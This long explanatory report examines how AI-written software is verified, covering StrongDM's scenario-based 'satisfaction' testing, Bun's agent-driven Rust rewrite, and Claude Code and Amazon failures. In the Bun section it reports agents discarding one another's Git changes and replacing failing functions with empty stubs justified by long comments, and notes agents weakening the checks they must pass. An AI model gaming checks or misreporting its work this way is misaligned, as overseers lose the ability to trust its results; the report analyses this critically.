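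### Satisfaction, and what 3,000 clean runs mean

StrongDM replaces the usual pass or fail result of a test suite with "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy says this is because much of the team's software contains AI agents, which can handle the same request differently each time. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, and there may be no single right answer for a test to check against.

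The software the team demonstrated in October 2025 managed people's permissions across several connected services. Suppose one of its scenarios reads: "A contractor asks in Slack to see the payroll spreadsheet. Her manager approves it for one day. She can open the spreadsheet today and can't open it tomorrow." Simulated employees act this out 3,000 times with different names, jobs and wording, and the judge accepts 2,955 of the runs:

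satisfaction = 2,955 ÷ 3,000 = 98.5%

In 40 of the 45 bad runs, say, the manager had to approve the request twice, and in the other five the contractor could still read the payroll the next day. The score counts the annoyance and the security failure equally. If the team pools this scenario with nine others that had 3,000 perfect runs each, the 45 failures barely lower the combined score, which is 29,955 out of 30,000, or 99.85 per cent. Somebody has to look at the failures and decide which ones the software must never produce.

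Now suppose the agents fix both problems and the next 3,000 runs are all satisfactory. As with Vercel's 671 changes, no failures doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. These are the chances that 3,000 runs would miss a fault entirely:

- fault in 1 run in 1,000: 0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%
- fault in 1 run in 10,000: 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 74%

The team could be fairly confident that the scenario fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably have gone undetected. If customers made 20,000 such requests a month, that fault would let about two contractors a month keep access to the payroll. To be equally confident that the scenario fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs.

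This arithmetic assumes that the runs vary as real requests do. If each simulated employee belongs to only one department but a tenth of real contractors belong to two, the runs will never test what happens to that tenth, however many there are. Repeating an identical run adds nothing unless the software behaves differently from one run to the next. The clean runs should also come after the last change to the code. Agents that keep changing the code until they get 3,000 clean runs may eventually get them by luck, so StrongDM's condition that scenarios must stay passing is useful.

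### Copies of Slack and Okta

Thousands of runs against the real Slack would exceed its request limits, cost money and might trigger its abuse defences. So the team built imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Sheets and Okta, which handles company logins. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. At 3,000 an hour, the 30,000 runs above would take ten hours. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service, and repeat a run under the same conditions to study a fault.

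Simon Willison, a software developer, saw the October demonstration and wrote about it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (2026). As he understood it, the team made each copy by giving a coding agent the service's public documentation and having it write a program that responds in the same way. Taylor, who built the copies, added that he aimed for full compatibility with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to connect to each service. The team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

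The limit of one failure in 1,000 applies to the copy, and it may not hold for the real service if the two differ in a way the team hasn't found. Suppose the real spreadsheet service lets someone keep reading an open document for an hour after losing permission, while the copy closes it at once. All 3,000 simulated runs would end correctly, but every real contractor who left the payroll open could read it for another hour.

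In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's post, one commenter objected that an imitation built from documentation can itself be wrong, which would make the test results wrong too. Taylor's use of client libraries partly answers this, because other people wrote those libraries and are unlikely to have misread the documentation in the same way as an agent. But a working library shows only that the copy handles that library's requests properly, and it might never reveal the extra hour. Services also change after they are copied, which is why a former StrongDM customer in the same discussion predicted "constant breakage". Running a few scenarios against the real services throughout the product's life would catch some of the copies' errors.

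### When the judge makes the author's mistake

Even with perfect copies, the judge can approve the wrong behaviour. A commenter in Hacker News' *Building Attractor* gave the example of a feature that must be unavailable to users in a certain country. The coding agent identifies the country from a label called `X-Country`, which the user's own software sends, and says so in the documentation. A testing agent reads the documentation, sends requests with various country labels and reports that the block works, even though anyone in the blocked country can use the feature by changing the label.

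Another commenter was sure that a language model would handle such a check easily. Neither of them ran the test, so the exchange doesn't establish how often a judge would be fooled. More runs wouldn't help, because a judge that accepts the label once will accept it 3,000 times and report 100 per cent satisfaction.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) calls this arrangement circular, because a judge built on the same kind of model as the coding agent can share the agent's blind spots, and so can the agent's own tests. Using a different model as the judge may help a little, as it may have in Song's experiment with planted errors.

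A more direct remedy is to have people judge a sample of the runs and see how often the AI judge agrees. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for a panel of three models that graded AI code reviews, and found almost perfect agreement on 40 samples. The panel's task was easier, since it only had to decide whether a review mentioned a known bug. McCarthy's account gives no comparable figure for StrongDM's judge.

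### Who checks the scenarios

In a company blog post, StrongDM says that people still define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints. On Hacker News, the team said that human judgment is needed to decide what to build and what "done" means. But one member said that he doesn't write specifications by hand and instead develops them with language models, along with the system that validates the software.

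If a model drafts the scenarios, someone has to review them for what it left out. One commenter argued that the specification and scenarios have become the code, because people curate them in the same way. This is a fair description, though plain-language scenarios have an advantage over code because a payroll manager could read the one about the contractor and object to it. That advantage shrinks as the documents get longer. Attractor, the team's coding agent, is available as a written specification for others to build from, and a reader who had Claude build it said the specification was 6,000 to 7,000 lines long. People may skim that much text, as reviewers skim large diffs.

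### Faults that no scenario mentions

Missing scenarios matter most for security, especially in a product that manages permissions. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and insecure code passes them to the database. SQL injection is a famous attack, and an agent could try it on every form, so a Hacker News commenter went too far in arguing that testers won't try it unless an engineer who understands the code tells them to. StrongDM does list "adversarial use" among the things to feed into its loop. The objection is stronger for flaws specific to one program, because a tester who can't see the code may have no reason to try the one request that exploits the flaw.

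StrongDM's rule forbids only human review, so a software factory could have an AI read the code as well as run it. Yang and colleagues tested how well that might work on past bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They gave AI reviewers the changes that contained the bugs, without saying that anything was wrong. On 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments 71.9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7 per cent of the time.

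The best reviewer found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2 per cent of those that people had missed and discovered only afterwards. Results were much worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge that wasn't in the diff. The reviewers also did worse on large changes and were sometimes misled by a description or comment. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in review.

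The study had no scenarios, so it doesn't directly test StrongDM's method. The reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and even the best one ran code in only about a tenth of its steps. Scenarios might therefore catch many of the bugs that reviewer missed. Nobody has measured how many bugs would get past both the reviewer and the scenarios.

### Code that works but is hard to maintain

Outsiders could read some of the factory's code when StrongDM released CXDB, a database of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversations. One Hacker News reader looked at a few files for a few minutes and found several likely bugs, but didn't know the project well enough to be certain of them. The code often ignored errors and carried on with a default value. In some cases it also decided what to do by searching for words in its own error messages, so rewording a message could change the program's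 behaviour. One block of code ran to 800 lines.

Validation from the outside can miss faults such as ignored errors. As long as the disk works, a program that ignores disk errors behaves just like one that handles them. A scenario would expose the fault only if it made the disk fail.

A member of the team thanked the reader and said he would set agents to work on the problems. He said the team had decided to release the code only days earlier, and conceded that human experts could still beat the models in general, though by a shrinking margin. Using agents for the repairs fits the team's method, but the agents now had a list of faults that a person had found by reading the code, which the factory's rules forbid.

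Commenters also argued about slow code. One had asked an AI to delete an entry from a hash map, a structure that can find any entry directly, and the AI wrote code that searched through every entry instead. The code passed its tests but would get slower as the data grew. Another replied that a team can set a time limit and test for it without looking at the code. A third pointed out that two operations can each meet their time limits but take too long when run one after the other, and that no team can specify every combination. Messy code also makes the factory more expensive to run, because agents have to process more text to make each change.

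### Who answers for code that nobody has read

A Stanford Law School article asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error that no person saw. It could be the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. The article argues that product liability, professional licensing and contracts developed without considering software whose code no person has read.

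The article also describes a problem for customers. An honest seller who is asked how the software was made would have to answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it on copies of the buyer's services, and the satisfaction score was high enough. No industry standard defines a sufficient score, and no audit method covers such testing. The seller's contract probably contains the same disclaimers that companies used when engineers read the code. The article suggests that a confident seller could instead offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores or the range of scenarios tested. According to the article, no seller is known to have done so, and insurers and investors would probably resist.

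According to the article, StrongDM's design makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person, but the team's working habits weaken that point. Only one person at a time is in charge of each codebase, the specifications and plans stay with the code, and CXDB keeps a permanent record of what agents said and did. An investigator could probably find out which agent made a change and who was in charge, but that person may never have understood the change.

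In March 2026, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a product with Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, that is meant to prove that a verified person authorised what an agent did. That would identify someone to hold responsible, but it wouldn't show that they knew what they were authorising.

Stanford Law School is most worried about repairs. If engineers stop reading code for years, they may lose the skill, and nobody will be able to explain a failure when the agents can't. The team says newcomers can ask an agent how the code works. That should work for routine problems, but it relies on the same kind of model that may have misunderstood the code in the first place.

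### Results, cost and what happened next

By late 2026, StrongDM had published no defect rate or security findings for software made this way, and no comparison of its costs with those of an ordinary team. Commenters asked for such figures in February. One person who had seen the demonstrations replied that three people had produced well over two to four times what he would have expected in three months. That is an impression of how much the team built, and it doesn't measure how many defects the software had.

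The only cost figure is a target from McCarthy, who wrote that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculated that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, or $60,000 for a team of three, and said the method would interest him far less at that price. One of the three engineers later said that spending the money is easy but staying "reliably productive" while doing so is hard.

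There may also be little evidence from customers who have used software built this way. Stanford Law School wrote that the factory was "not a research prototype", but Willison, in a comment preserved on frontpage, said it was the approach of StrongDM's AI lab and not yet how the company built its main product. The main product's record is therefore not evidence for or against the method.

StrongDM had agreed to be sold to Delinea before the team published its rules. Ordman (2026) announced on 5 March that the deal was complete, in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. Willison had heard that Delinea wanted the main business and that the lab had nothing to do with the deal. McCarthy has since founded another company, Diffusion. According to his conference profile on Sched, it builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

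## Bun's million-line rewrite, accepted on its test suite

StrongDM's team was building something new, so somebody had to supply a scenario for everything the software should do. Bun's developers had an advantage because they were translating a program that already worked. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. About 50 agent workflows converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and a single pull request added just over a million lines.

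Most of the public evidence about the rewrite comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the project. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude Fable 5, the model that did much of the work before the model's public release.

A team working at the pace of Fagan's inspection meetings would have needed more than six years to review the pull request. Sumner merged it on the day the test suite last passed.

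### Tests that don't depend on the language

In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves once the program no longer needs it. A program that releases memory too early or twice can crash, and one that never releases it gradually uses up the machine's memory. Bun kept having such bugs, partly because it mixes memory that JavaScript manages automatically with memory that Bun's own code manages by hand. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand, and they couldn't have fixed anything else during that time. The agents' work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

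The agents translated the Zig code to Rust file by file, keeping the old structure and changing as little behaviour as possible. Engineers who knew the Zig code could recognise the Rust code, and the existing tests would still apply. Those tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so Bun can run them whatever language it is written in. Willison points out that this let them serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation of the same product should pass.

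Tests that call a program's internal functions are harder to reuse after a rewrite. Someone translating the web shop into another language would have to translate the discount rule's unit tests too, and might make the same mistake in the code and the tests. A test that buys a teaspoon through the website would work unchanged.

Such a suite can outlast several versions of the code. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, said that programming languages used to lock projects in, but that Bun could now probably move to almost any language in a week or two. A team in that position might reasonably put more care into its tests than into code it may soon replace.

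### What replaced reading every line

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the patterns in Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the guide's length as about 600 lines. One rule in it banned Rust's standard tools for files and networks, because Bun has its own. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them over himself.

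He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the Zig original and the guides, and another applied their corrections. The full run worked the same way, with up to 64 agents at once. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, so they didn't see the first agent's reasoning, and they were told to look for reasons the code was wrong.

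None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents treated as a list of tasks. After that they got Bun's basic commands running, then the tests on one machine, and finally the whole suite in CI.

Before the merge, an AI reviewer that had only the diff caught a fault in code that closes a pipe, a channel between two programs. The code called the libuv library, which closes the pipe slightly later and needs the memory that describes the pipe until then. But Rust released that memory as soon as the block of code ended. libuv would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and the program would then have released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. A test might have passed too, because released memory often keeps its old contents for a while. The fix was to stop Rust from releasing the memory automatically.

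Sumner doesn't report how many faults the AI reviewers found or what share they missed. The reviewers were also instances of Claude checking Claude's work, so they may have tended to miss some of the same kinds of faults that Claude missed when writing the code.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading what the workflows produced and correcting their instructions. About two minutes into the full run, for example, agents sharing a copy of the code began to hide and discard one another's changes with Git, the tool that tracks versions. He had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the Git commands they had used. Later, when agents were told to make the code compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within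 hours.

Correcting the instructions can be more efficient than correcting a diff, because one new rule can prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files. But someone has to notice the pattern, and Sumner could because he had written the first version of Bun. Unlike StrongDM's engineers, he also read code. He compared much of the Zig and Rust side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between them. Gergely's conditions for repeating the project include an engineer who knows the codebase well and an extremely strong test suite.

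### From 99.8 per cent to a full pass

Sumner gives these figures for the suite that the Rust version passed:

| System | Test files | Tests | Individual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Early reports gave a slightly lower pass rate. In *Bun, Zig, and Rust*, West described a tweet in which Sumner said 99.8 per cent of the suite passed. devtake still used that figure after the merge and treated the other 0.2 per cent, which on Linux would be about 120 tests, as unverifiable. But according to the pull request's description, which Hulk in Public quoted in *I've Given Up on Bun*, the code passes the existing suite on all platforms.

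The two figures probably describe different days. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first CI run. By 11 May, each of the six combinations of operating system and processor had passed the full suite at least once. All six passed on 14 May in the build that Sumner merged.

The last build passed on all six platforms, as had at least three earlier builds, but the four builds just before it had failures on all six. The code kept changing between builds, so the agents may have fixed the remaining faults. But if some tests fail at random, the last build may have passed by luck. Running the suite several more times on the final code would have helped show which explanation was right.

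Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked the tests were running. This matters because agents sometimes weaken the checks they have to pass, as MacIver found. The agents could still have changed a test itself, for example by loosening its expected answer.

### Faults that appeared after the merge

On 14 May, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. The Rust version first went out as a preview for people willing to try it. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it on 17 June, and Willison confirmed that his own copy contained an unreleased version of Bun. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August. The translation had taken 11 days, and the stable release took another 14 weeks, although the team also added many features in that time.

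The team used part of the interval for further checks. Anthropic's security tool reviewed the code 11 times. Fuzzers ran Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files and code, 100 billion times. When a fuzzer found a bug, Claude proposed a fix and a person reviewed it. This process led to about 15 pull requests.

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite and had fixed them all. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a check that a program makes on itself as it runs. In Bun's Zig code, the code inside an assertion always ran, but Rust omits the equivalent assertion from the build that users receive. The code inside this one also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in developers' builds and sometimes failed for users. Tests would catch this only if they ran on the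 same kind of build that users get.

Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. The Zig code stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048, and the Rust code used blocks of 64. The smaller blocks cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The test suite evidently had no project that large. A comment beside the number described it as a "stand-in", so someone reading the file could have caught the mistake without running any tests, and a text search for temporary values might have found it too.

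More regressions appeared after the stable release. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1, from 4 September, list 202 fixed issues and label about 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. In one, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. In another, names on some private networks no longer resolved on macOS. The notes don't separate faults in the translation from faults in the new features, so the 15 can't simply be added to Sumner's 19. A day after 1.4.1, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two more regressions, both introduced in that version.

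These numbers, which look small beside a million lines, include only what people noticed and reported. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. In one test, the Zig version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, and the Rust version used 0.6.

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities appears to have had no entry for the Rust version of Bun by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of safety, because that version had been in stable use for less than four months and not every security problem gets an entry. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24910* (2026) describes a flaw in how Bun decided which packages to trust, but it affected versions before 1.3.5, which were written in Zig.

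### What critics say

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million unreviewed lines when it hadn't caught the bugs in the Zig code. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but his question is a good one. The old version passed its tests and still had all the memory bugs that led Sumner to replace it. Passing the same tests therefore shows that the new version matches the old one in the behavior the tests cover, but gives little evidence about the rest.

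Rust's compiler partly addresses Kelley's argument, because it catches many of the memory faults that the suite had missed. But it can't check whether a limit of 270,272 filenames is too low. The regressions are the sort of fault his argument predicts. The long preview period was useful because users' own projects supplied cases the suite lacked.

Kelley also disputes Sumner's account of the team's earlier testing. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed the old version around the clock, while Kelley recalls Bun's developers saying in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. They may be describing different periods. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the project as careful engineering, pointing to the guides, the trial and the staged tests. That description of the process is fair, but the test suite it relied on could still have gaps.

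Other critics looked at how much of the code Rust's compiler checks. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't verify. In July, Bun had about 13,000 of these markings, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust. Sumner says 78 per cent of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library. Some are unavoidable because Bun depends on such libraries. The Zig version had no equivalent marking, so reviewers of the Rust version at least know where to look for unverified operations.

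The proportion, between 3 and 4 per cent, understates the risk, because a mistake in unsafe code can affect code outside the marked blocks. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises an issue filed within days of the merge. A function called `PathString::init` could leave supposedly safe code with a reference to memory the program had already released. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which would warn programmers to check how they used it.

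In the same week, according to kt3k's *2026 W20* (2026), the team began running Miri on parts of the code and fixed a serious memory fault. Miri executes Rust programs slowly and reports operations that break the language's rules. According to Rust's documentation, it can detect violations only in the run it executes. A Hacker News commenter likewise said that Miri would catch a problem with `PathString::init` only if somebody wrote a test that misused it.

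Some users objected mainly to how Sumner introduced the change. A commenter in Tildes' *Rewriting Bun in Rust* complained that he had merged it without human review or a transition period, which stranded other people's open pull requests and made their experience with the code useless. "Without human review" is an exaggeration, given how much Sumner says he read. But review by one person gives nobody else a chance to object or to learn the new code. Sumner replies that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. That may be true of the team, but it doesn't help someone whose half-finished contribution no longer fits.

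### Why an old version helps

Someone testing a new product has to work out the right answer for every test, but someone testing a translated program can take the answers from the old version. Testers call such a source of answers an oracle. Its main benefit is that a team can check cases that nobody has thought about individually.

Suppose the web shop translates its pricing code into another programming language and runs last year's 200,000 orders through both versions. The totals differ for 60 orders, so a person has only those to examine. If each contains exactly £50 of goods, the fault is easy to find. The comparison catches it even if nobody thought to test a £50 basket, because some customers had bought one. This check was not possible when the discount was new, because the shop had no earlier version of it to compare against.

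Sumner doesn't describe replaying real work through both versions of Bun on this scale before the merge. The test suite, and reviewers who read the Zig and Rust together, provided most of the comparison. Users could also compare the versions themselves. Prisma, whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, describes running the same script on both to investigate a memory leak that affected the old one.

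Comparing a new version with the old one can't reveal a fault that the new one has copied. The agents carried over a mistake in Bun's filename code that let the program write one place past the end of a list. The lower filename limit then made this mistake easier to trigger, and Bun crashed. In the web shop, both versions would refund £60 to the customer who had paid £54, and the comparison would report a match.

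The old version's behaviour may also be worse than the new version's. One of Bun's tests gave it a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version would run out of space. The Rust version needed less space and could read the file, so it failed the test. A person or an agent had to recognise this as an improvement.

Choosing what to compare with also takes judgment. When a program connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the site's name. Until version 1.4.1, Bun's `fetch()` could take that name from the Host header, a part of the request that some applications let their users set. According to Bun's notes, this default was insecure, but it matched one part of Node.js, the older program that Bun imitates. The notes recommend upgrading the affected applications. Another part of Node.js took the name from the web address,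 as Bun now does.

The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the rewrite when they dismiss it because the agents had an oracle to check their work against. He argues that AI can produce and refine very complex software for anyone who can build a system to verify it. For a translation, most of that system may already exist. When a new feature copies Node.js, the team can borrow Node's own tests, and Sumner and colleagues added 1,517 of them for version 1.4. Features that Bun's developers invented are much harder to verify because there are no such tests to borrow.

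## Two failures in production, at Anthropic and Amazon, and the remedies chosen

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it seemed less clever than before. People who hit one of Bun's regressions could usually be more specific about what had broken. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem in Claude Code to three separate changes, one of which had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. In the same period, outages at Amazon led to reports that senior engineers there would have to approve AI-assisted changes, though Amazon denies this.

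### How Claude Code came to discard its own reasoning

When Claude works on a task, it writes out its reasoning. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back to the model with each new request, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To avoid processing a long conversation from scratch every time, Anthropic stores the processed text in a cache, which drops a conversation after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user with 900,000 tokens (fragments of words) in a conversation takes an hour's break, the conversation is no longer in the cache when they send their next message, and processing it all again uses up a significant part of their allowance.

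On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would instruct Anthropic's servers to clear all but the latest block of reasoning. It was supposed to do this once and then go back to sending all the reasoning, but it repeated the instruction on every later turn.

Suppose an engineer at the web shop is working on the refund code with Claude Code and takes a 70-minute lunch. Block A is Claude's last block of reasoning before lunch, and blocks B, C and D are the ones it writes in reply to her next messages.

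| Request after lunch | Reasoning Claude should receive | Reasoning Claude receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | A |
| Second | A, B | B |
| Third | A, B, C | C |
| Fourth | A, B, C, D | D |

The first request is correct. If block B explains why the customer should get back £54 and not £60, Claude has lost that explanation by the third request, though it can still see the edit it made. Interrupting Claude made the problem worse, because a message sent while it was using a tool started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its unfinished work.

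Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The fault also undid the saving, because the repeated clearing made later requests miss the cache too. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly. It fixed the fault on 10 April, after 15 days.

### Why the checks missed it

Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, so the case isn't evidence about AI-written code in particular. Anthropic also doesn't explain every miss, but its description of the fault suggests some likely reasons.

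The fault arose from how Claude Code, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning feature interacted, and some of the code needed to understand it was in other repositories. A reviewer who saw only the diff may have been unable to tell that the instruction would stay switched on. The web shop's refund fault is hard to spot for the same reason. Several people and automated reviewers checked the change to Claude Code, but adding reviewers helps little if they all lack the same information.

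The unit tests probably passed because each piece worked on its own. Claude Code sent a request to remove old reasoning, and the servers removed it. An end-to-end test, which runs the whole product as a user would, could have caught the fault only by simulating an hour's break and then sending more than one message. Someone testing the new feature would naturally check that it cleared the old reasoning, which it did. A better test, though easier to think of in hindsight, would move the clock forward 61 minutes, send three messages, and check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first reply.

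Anthropic's staff also use Claude Code, but two unrelated experiments made the fault hard for them to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned how the servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the fault even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

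### How users exposed it

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, before the memory fault existed. On 4 March it had reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. The memory fault followed three weeks later, and in mid-April a change to Claude's instructions made its coding worse too. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems.

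Anthropic credits the users who sent reports through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Stella Laurenzo went further and published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Unlike a single bad session, these logs could show a change over time, and she found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she described closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

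Relying on users to notice problems is slow and damages their trust in the company. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's early replies implied that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". This approach also works only when users are watching. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude notices a drop in quality and can correct it, while an automated pipeline may carry on for three more tasks before anything looks wrong.

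### What the back-test shows

Anthropic later ran its AI review tool, Code Review, on the pull requests that had introduced the memory fault. When given the related repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is adding support for reviews that use code from multiple repositories.

This supports Monperrus's point that an AI reviewer can take in more of the surrounding code than a person reading a diff. But it is only one fault, and the engineers already knew it was there and which repositories mattered. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model or how many false warnings the tool gave. It also doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the fault without the extra code, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the extra code. Opus 4.7 went on sale three weeks after the fault reached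 users, so a customer with a similar fault in March could not have used it.

### A change that passed weeks of evaluation

The mid-April change added two sentences of plain English to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, the sentences limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no decline in its evaluations, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

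While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the word limits on 20 April.

Careful reading would probably not have prevented this, because the sentences are clear and contain no mistake, and their effect on coding appears only when the model runs. Testing was the right kind of check, but the first set of tests was too narrow.

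Even a suitable test can miss a drop of this size. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly what its 3 per cent measures, but suppose an evaluation has 500 coding tasks, and the true success rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent. The standard error, or typical random variation, of the difference between one run with each prompt is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

so chance could easily hide the drop. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a team would need about 2,900 attempts with each prompt. Using the same tasks for both prompts can reduce that number, but the team would have to repeat the exercise for each model and each line it wanted to test.

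The code for the earlier change to reasoning effort did what Anthropic intended. The company's evaluations had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, which it judged a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Most users had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, so a team that counted how many switched back might have concluded that they were satisfied.

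### Whether Anthropic's remedies would have worked

Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This remedy suits the problem caused by the word limits, because a broader set of evaluations revealed that problem. It would have caught the memory fault only if one of the evaluations included an hour's break, and there would be no reason to include one in an evaluation made of ordinary coding tasks.

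More of Anthropic's staff will also use the same version as customers. That would remove some differences between what staff and customers see, including experiments that run only inside the company. But engineers had tested the customers' version and still missed the memory fault, so this remedy might not have been enough to catch it.

Anthropic will add soak periods for changes that could make Claude less capable, running each change for a while before more people receive it. This gives slow faults time to appear, such as the memory fault, which occurred only after at least an hour of idle time. But the display experiment could have hidden that fault from staff for the whole period. The word limits had already gone through weeks of internal testing, so running the same evaluations for longer would probably have found nothing.

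Anthropic will also release these changes gradually, which looks like the most useful remedy for the memory fault. A gradual release would have let it compare users with and without the change on the same day, and so separate the change's effects from those of the lower reasoning effort. The comparison would have needed a measurement that the fault altered. Quality is hard to measure in everyday use, but cache misses are easy to count. Suppose that 10 per cent of requests normally miss the cache, that one request in 20 comes from a session resumed after a long break, and that the fault made all of those miss. The overall miss rate would rise to 14.5 per cent (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100), and the rate among resumed sessions would rise from 10 to 100 per cent. The change was meant to save processing, so the team already had a reason to watch the miss rate.

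Someone would still have had to recognise that the change needed this treatment. Anthropic had thought of it as an efficiency improvement, which might not have seemed likely to make Claude less capable. Vercel's risk labels have the same weakness, since the extra checks apply only to changes that a person or model has classed as risky.

### What caused Amazon's outages

There is much less evidence about Amazon than about Anthropic, which published a detailed account. Amazon published two short rebuttals of Financial Times articles. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the rebuttals to 20 February and 11 March. Most of the other details come from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to employees.

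Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The causes of two have become public. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and says Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. NDTV reports that 6.3 million orders were lost and that someone had deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

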